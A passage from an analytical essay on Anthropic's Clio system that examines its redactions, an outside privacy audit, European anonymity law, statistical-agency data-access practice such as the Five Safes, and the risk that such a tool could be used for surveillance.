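$$(1-r)\,p \quad\text{and}\quad (1-r)\,p+r.$$

With Stanford's 4.28%, the true value behind a published figure of 50% could be anywhere from 48% to 52%, which hardly matters, but the true value behind a published 1% could be as high as 5.2%. The real error is probably much smaller, because Anthropic edited some clusters instead of deleting them, and the affected clusters are unlikely to all describe the same behavior. But the table covers only the clusters that staff reviewed, not those Clio's filters had already dropped. Oxford's percentage also leaves out the facet that Anthropic removed entirely.

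METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) handles redactions more convincingly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models for the assessment. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers therefore had an outsider's judgment of whether the missing information mattered. The teams in the Clio pilot could not make that judgment because they never saw the withheld text.

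They also had to take Anthropic's word that the sample was random and that the final run used their settings, since everything ran on Anthropic's servers. An auditor could test some of this while exposing few people's conversations. If the auditor read 300 random conversations in a secure room and every one fitted its cluster, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. The auditor could also write a thousand artificial conversations, have Anthropic mix them into a sample, and count how many landed in the right clusters. That would show whether Clio loses certain topics, though only for the run the auditor watched.

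### The Imperial College audit

Anthropic also gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London all the clusters that Anthropic planned to publish. The lab studies privacy mainly from an attacker's point of view. It had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. It could not identify any user or find any other violation of Anthropic's threat model, the document that defines which attacks and harms count.

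The lab did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. When many unrelated people use the same tool, its wording can appear in all their conversations, and enough of that wording may remain in the cluster's description to identify the tool. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm because it doesn't show who used the tool. Besides raising its minimum group sizes, the company plans to reduce the amount of distinctive wording that descriptions carry over and to run the lab's method on future releases itself.

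The result compares well with Anthropic's earlier release of interview transcripts, from which Li traced several scientists to their publications. Cluster descriptions contain far less information about any one person than transcripts do, and the audit is decent evidence that they are harder to attack.

It is still weaker evidence than a proof. Let $p$ be the chance, before the audit, that a release contains a cluster someone could trace to a person, and let $d$ be the chance that the auditors would find it. If they find nothing, the chance that such a cluster exists is

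$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d)+(1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 20% and the auditors would catch half of such leaks, finding none lowers the chance that one exists to 11%. The chance falls to 2.4% if they would catch nine in ten, but only to 18% if they would catch one in ten.

Anthropic's account gives neither an estimate of $d$ nor the number of clusters the lab examined closely. According to OpenAI, the most useful reports on outside tests state which claim the test was designed to check and give evidence that the result is valid. Anthropic stated the claim in detail. To provide evidence of validity, it could have planted a few made-up, traceable clusters among the real ones and checked whether the lab found them, much as it tested its own privacy grader in 2024.

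A proof of differential privacy would also protect against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* argues that developers without such a proof should at least explain why they don't need one. It concedes that Clio may not need one, partly because Anthropic does not share the data publicly. That reason does not apply to the pilot's clusters, which anyone can download.

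### What the threat model leaves out

The attacker in Anthropic's audit is an outsider who relies on public information. We therefore learn little from the audit about the people who could most easily recognize Maria, such as a colleague she told about her night shifts.

The model also rests on the assumption that planting conversations is impractical, which Annamalai and colleagues dispute. It does not cover Anthropic's internal use of Clio or the security of its servers. If an attacker distorted a study's results without exposing anyone, Anthropic would class that as a research integrity problem.

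These limits are sensible for an audit of one release, but they matter when people cite the audit as evidence that Clio is private in general. Anthropic has also revised the model since the lab used it, so the published version differs slightly from the one the lab tested against.

### Legal tests of anonymity

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. Anthropic can therefore share the published clusters freely if they are anonymous, but if they are personal data, the people in them have rights over that data.

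Anthropic borrowed the "motivated intruder" test from the UK. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, the intruder may also question people who know the target, and could be an estranged partner or a stalker. Anthropic's version is narrower because it limits the intruder to public information. But it is stricter about what counts as a successful attack. The ICO does not count an educated guess as a disclosure, while Anthropic may count narrowing a cluster to a small set of real people as a success.

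The ICO also expects publishers to repeat the test as circumstances change. In its example, a public authority releases yearly statistics about people in a program for three years, then refuses in the fourth because the program has shrunk, a high-profile event has made its members more interesting, and news reports have made them easier to recognize. The guidance is under review because the UK passed a new data law in 2025.

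The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 set three criteria, which Anthropic says it applies to each release:

- **No record isolation.** The data contain no combination of details that belongs to only one person.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual.

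Data that meet all three are anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous.

Totals, like individual records, can fail to protect privacy. In one of the EDPB's examples, a reader subtracts one salary total from another and learns what a single engineer earns. Clio's leftover counts are similar. If subtraction shows that a count is exactly one, that count arguably isolates a record, although it may be impossible to tell whose it is.

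To decide whether an inference depends on a person's data, the EDPB suggests producing the release twice, once with that person's records and once without. If the conclusion follows only from the version that includes them, the release relates to that person. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison. The test would be difficult to run on Clio because two runs on identical conversations give different clusters. An auditor would have to run each version many times to separate the person's effect from chance, and only Anthropic has the conversations needed to do this.

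The draft also makes it harder to rule out attackers. It lists partners, colleagues, rogue employees and foreign intelligence agencies as possible attackers, and warns against assuming that somebody lacks a motive. A publisher may still consider whether an attack would take far more resources than it was worth. Anthropic makes a similar argument about planted conversations. In one of the draft's examples, a research institute can disregard patients' friends and relatives because its data are kept secure and would be unlikely to reach them even after a leak. A company that publishes its data online cannot rule them out for that reason.

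The final test may differ from the one in the draft. The consultation on the draft closed on October 30, 2026, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz (2026), and the EU has been discussing changes to the GDPR, including to its definition of personal data.

### The comments on a failed bank

The draft relies heavily on a ruling of September 4, 2025, which the Court of Justice of the European Union summarizes in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

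The court decided three points that are relevant to conversations. An opinion always relates to the person who holds it, so nobody has to analyze the text to establish that link. Coded comments may be personal data for the agency, which can look up who wrote them, but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the writers. The agency had to tell people that Deloitte was a recipient even if Deloitte couldn't identify them, because that duty depends on what the agency knew when it collected the comments.

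By this reasoning, the same results could be anonymous for Stanford but personal data for Anthropic, which keeps the conversations. If so, Anthropic might have to tell users who receives the results. Whether the ruling applies to clusters is less certain, because Deloitte received individual comments, while Stanford received descriptions of groups, which may not relate to any single person.

The EDPB also says that a company needs a legal basis to anonymize personal data, must tell people that it does so, and should keep records of how it tested the result. These rules apply to Clio's first step, in which a model reads Maria's whole conversation, even if they don't apply to the published cluster.

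### Does any law require outside checks?

The main AI laws in the EU and California require companies to report individual serious events, but not to publish totals of misuse or open their conversation logs to independent auditors. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, such as a death or major damage to infrastructure. The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint experts to do it. The Act gives those experts access to the model but does not mention users' conversations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but not to hire outside auditors.

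Privacy regulators have stronger powers. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can audit a company and obtain any personal data it needs for its work. It could compare conversations with published clusters, which nobody in the pilot could do. But its job is to enforce privacy law, so it would have little reason to check whether a study's percentages were right.

Social media companies face wider duties. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish figures on the content they remove. The largest platforms and search engines must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The law covers a chatbot only to the extent that it works as one of these services. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material but does not require them to look for it.

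Other disclosure is voluntary. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* quotes OpenAI's answers for a reporting scheme based on the G7's code of conduct for AI. In those answers, OpenAI describes tests by the US and UK government institutes, METR and the evaluation group Apollo. The tests measure what a model can do, so they cannot show whether a company's figures on how people use it are correct.

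### How statistical agencies do it

Many agencies use a framework called the Five Safes to manage access to sensitive data. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) traces it to the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2003. The framework divides the risk of a disclosure into five parts that an agency can control separately. For example, an agency that lets researchers see very detailed records can offset the added risk with a locked room and stricter checks on what they take out. The definitions below follow the UK Data Service.

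| Part | Usual practice at an agency | Anthropic's 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Trains and approves researchers | Chose three groups it knew, under contract |
| Safe projects | Approves studies that serve the public good | Reviewed each study for legal and privacy risks |
| Safe settings | Provides a secure room or server | Kept all conversations on its own servers |
| Safe data | Treats records to protect confidentiality | Gave researchers no records at all |
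| Safe outputs | Checks results before they leave | Filtered clusters by software, then had staff read them |

Anthropic used some form of all five, but the researchers in its pilot could not see the records, so the company had to check for mistakes as well as leaks. In an agency's secure room, approved researchers work directly with the records and can see when a category doesn't fit, so the agency's staff only have to check that the results don't expose anyone.

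Output checking is slow. According to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*, officers check everything that researchers ask to take out of the Office for National Statistics' secure service. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes this work as costly and understaffed, and presents software that automates part of it. Anthropic also found its pilot slow and expensive to run, and calls this an obstacle to admitting more researchers.

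The closest match to the pilot is an arrangement the US Census Bureau used for a survey of incomes. Researchers wrote their analysis code using artificial records that resembled the real ones. The Bureau then ran the code on the confidential records and reviewed the results before releasing them. Anthropic's pilot used WildChat in place of artificial records, but nobody designed WildChat to resemble Claude's traffic, which is why some questions that worked on it failed later. Artificial conversations modeled on real Claude use would be better for testing questions in advance, provided they did not leak anything from the real conversations.

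OpenSAFELY, a British system for research on patients' records, has gone furthest in making the process visible. As the Bennett Institute (2025) explains, researchers test their code on dummy data and must publish it online before it runs on real records. The system runs the code without showing them the records, and a public website lists every job, who requested it and what it does. Researchers then apply disclosure controls to their results, and two trained checkers review the results, according to OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server*.

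A public log of this kind would help with the problem of missing results. If Anthropic listed every research run of Clio and the questions Anthropic asked in each, outsiders could see if, for example, it had run ten studies and published only two. Anthropic already publishes the questions and selection criteria for the studies it releases, but not for the ones it doesn't release.

Critics doubt that the Five Safes prove much. *Not fit for Purpose* (2020) argues that agencies rarely test supposedly safe data against active attackers, and that adding more suppression may give only an impression of privacy. By that standard, Anthropic did better than many agencies when it paid for an attack. It also published Clio's main prompts, which let Annamalai and colleagues build a copy and break it without the company's help.

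Other AI companies use different parts of this practice. OpenAI linked messages to job data in a clean room with a minimum group size, and Google published the method behind Urania and its proof. Outsiders can check Google's mathematics, but they have to trust that Google runs the software it described.

### Could the same tool serve surveillance?

A system like Clio could be used for political surveillance with few changes. An operator could ask whether a user has criticized the president or plans to join a strike, instead of asking what task the user wants done. Clio's safety runs already connect results to accounts, and adding one more yes-or-no question would be easy.

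Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse a system like Clio to interfere with civil liberties, and civil society experts they consulted raised the question of government access. They defend publishing the system partly by arguing that its techniques were not new. That is a fair reply to the worry that governments could learn new techniques from the paper, but there is still a risk in having a working system already connected to millions of people's conversations.

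The paper proposes several safeguards. An outsider could verify some of them, though only with the company's cooperation or a regulator's powers.

| Safeguard | Weakness | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Few staff have access | The company can approve more people | Inspect access logs that staff cannot alter |
| Clio keeps summaries, not whole conversations | A summary is easier to search | Examine the stored records |
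| Limits on how long data are kept | The company can extend them | Use a test account and later request its data |
| No analysis by geography | Language or the text itself can reveal location | Read the questions asked in every run |
| No automatic bans based on clusters | Staff can still ban people one by one | Compare a sample of bans with the evidence |

A safeguard can change, as the limit on geographic analysis did. The 2024 paper states that Clio does not support such analysis, but in September 2025 Anthropic's Economic Index broke down Claude use by country and US state. Totals for whole countries reveal far less than tracking protesters in one town would, but outsiders know about the change only because Anthropic published the results.

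The strongest check would combine OpenSAFELY's public log with attestation, the hardware method for proving which program is running. If only an approved version of Clio could unlock the conversations, and it recorded every question in the log, an employee could not secretly run a political search. A government could still order a company to keep a search out of the log. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced anything like this for consumer conversations.

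Governments may be able to get the results of monitoring without running the tool themselves. The EDPB points out that police and intelligence agencies often have wide legal powers to gather data. An agency that obtained the results of a safety run would get a list of users already sorted by subject, with a link to each account. In China, rules from 2023 require generative AI providers to report users who do something illegal with the service, so a provider whose monitoring finds such users must report them.

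Published research is much less useful for pursuing individuals, but it can harm groups. A government that saw a growing cluster of conversations in one minority's language about leaving the country could restrict travel for everyone who speaks it. Tamkin and colleagues recognize this harm. Anthropic's threat model covers it when a group is so small that its members could be exposed. Otherwise, the people who design and approve each study are responsible for addressing it.
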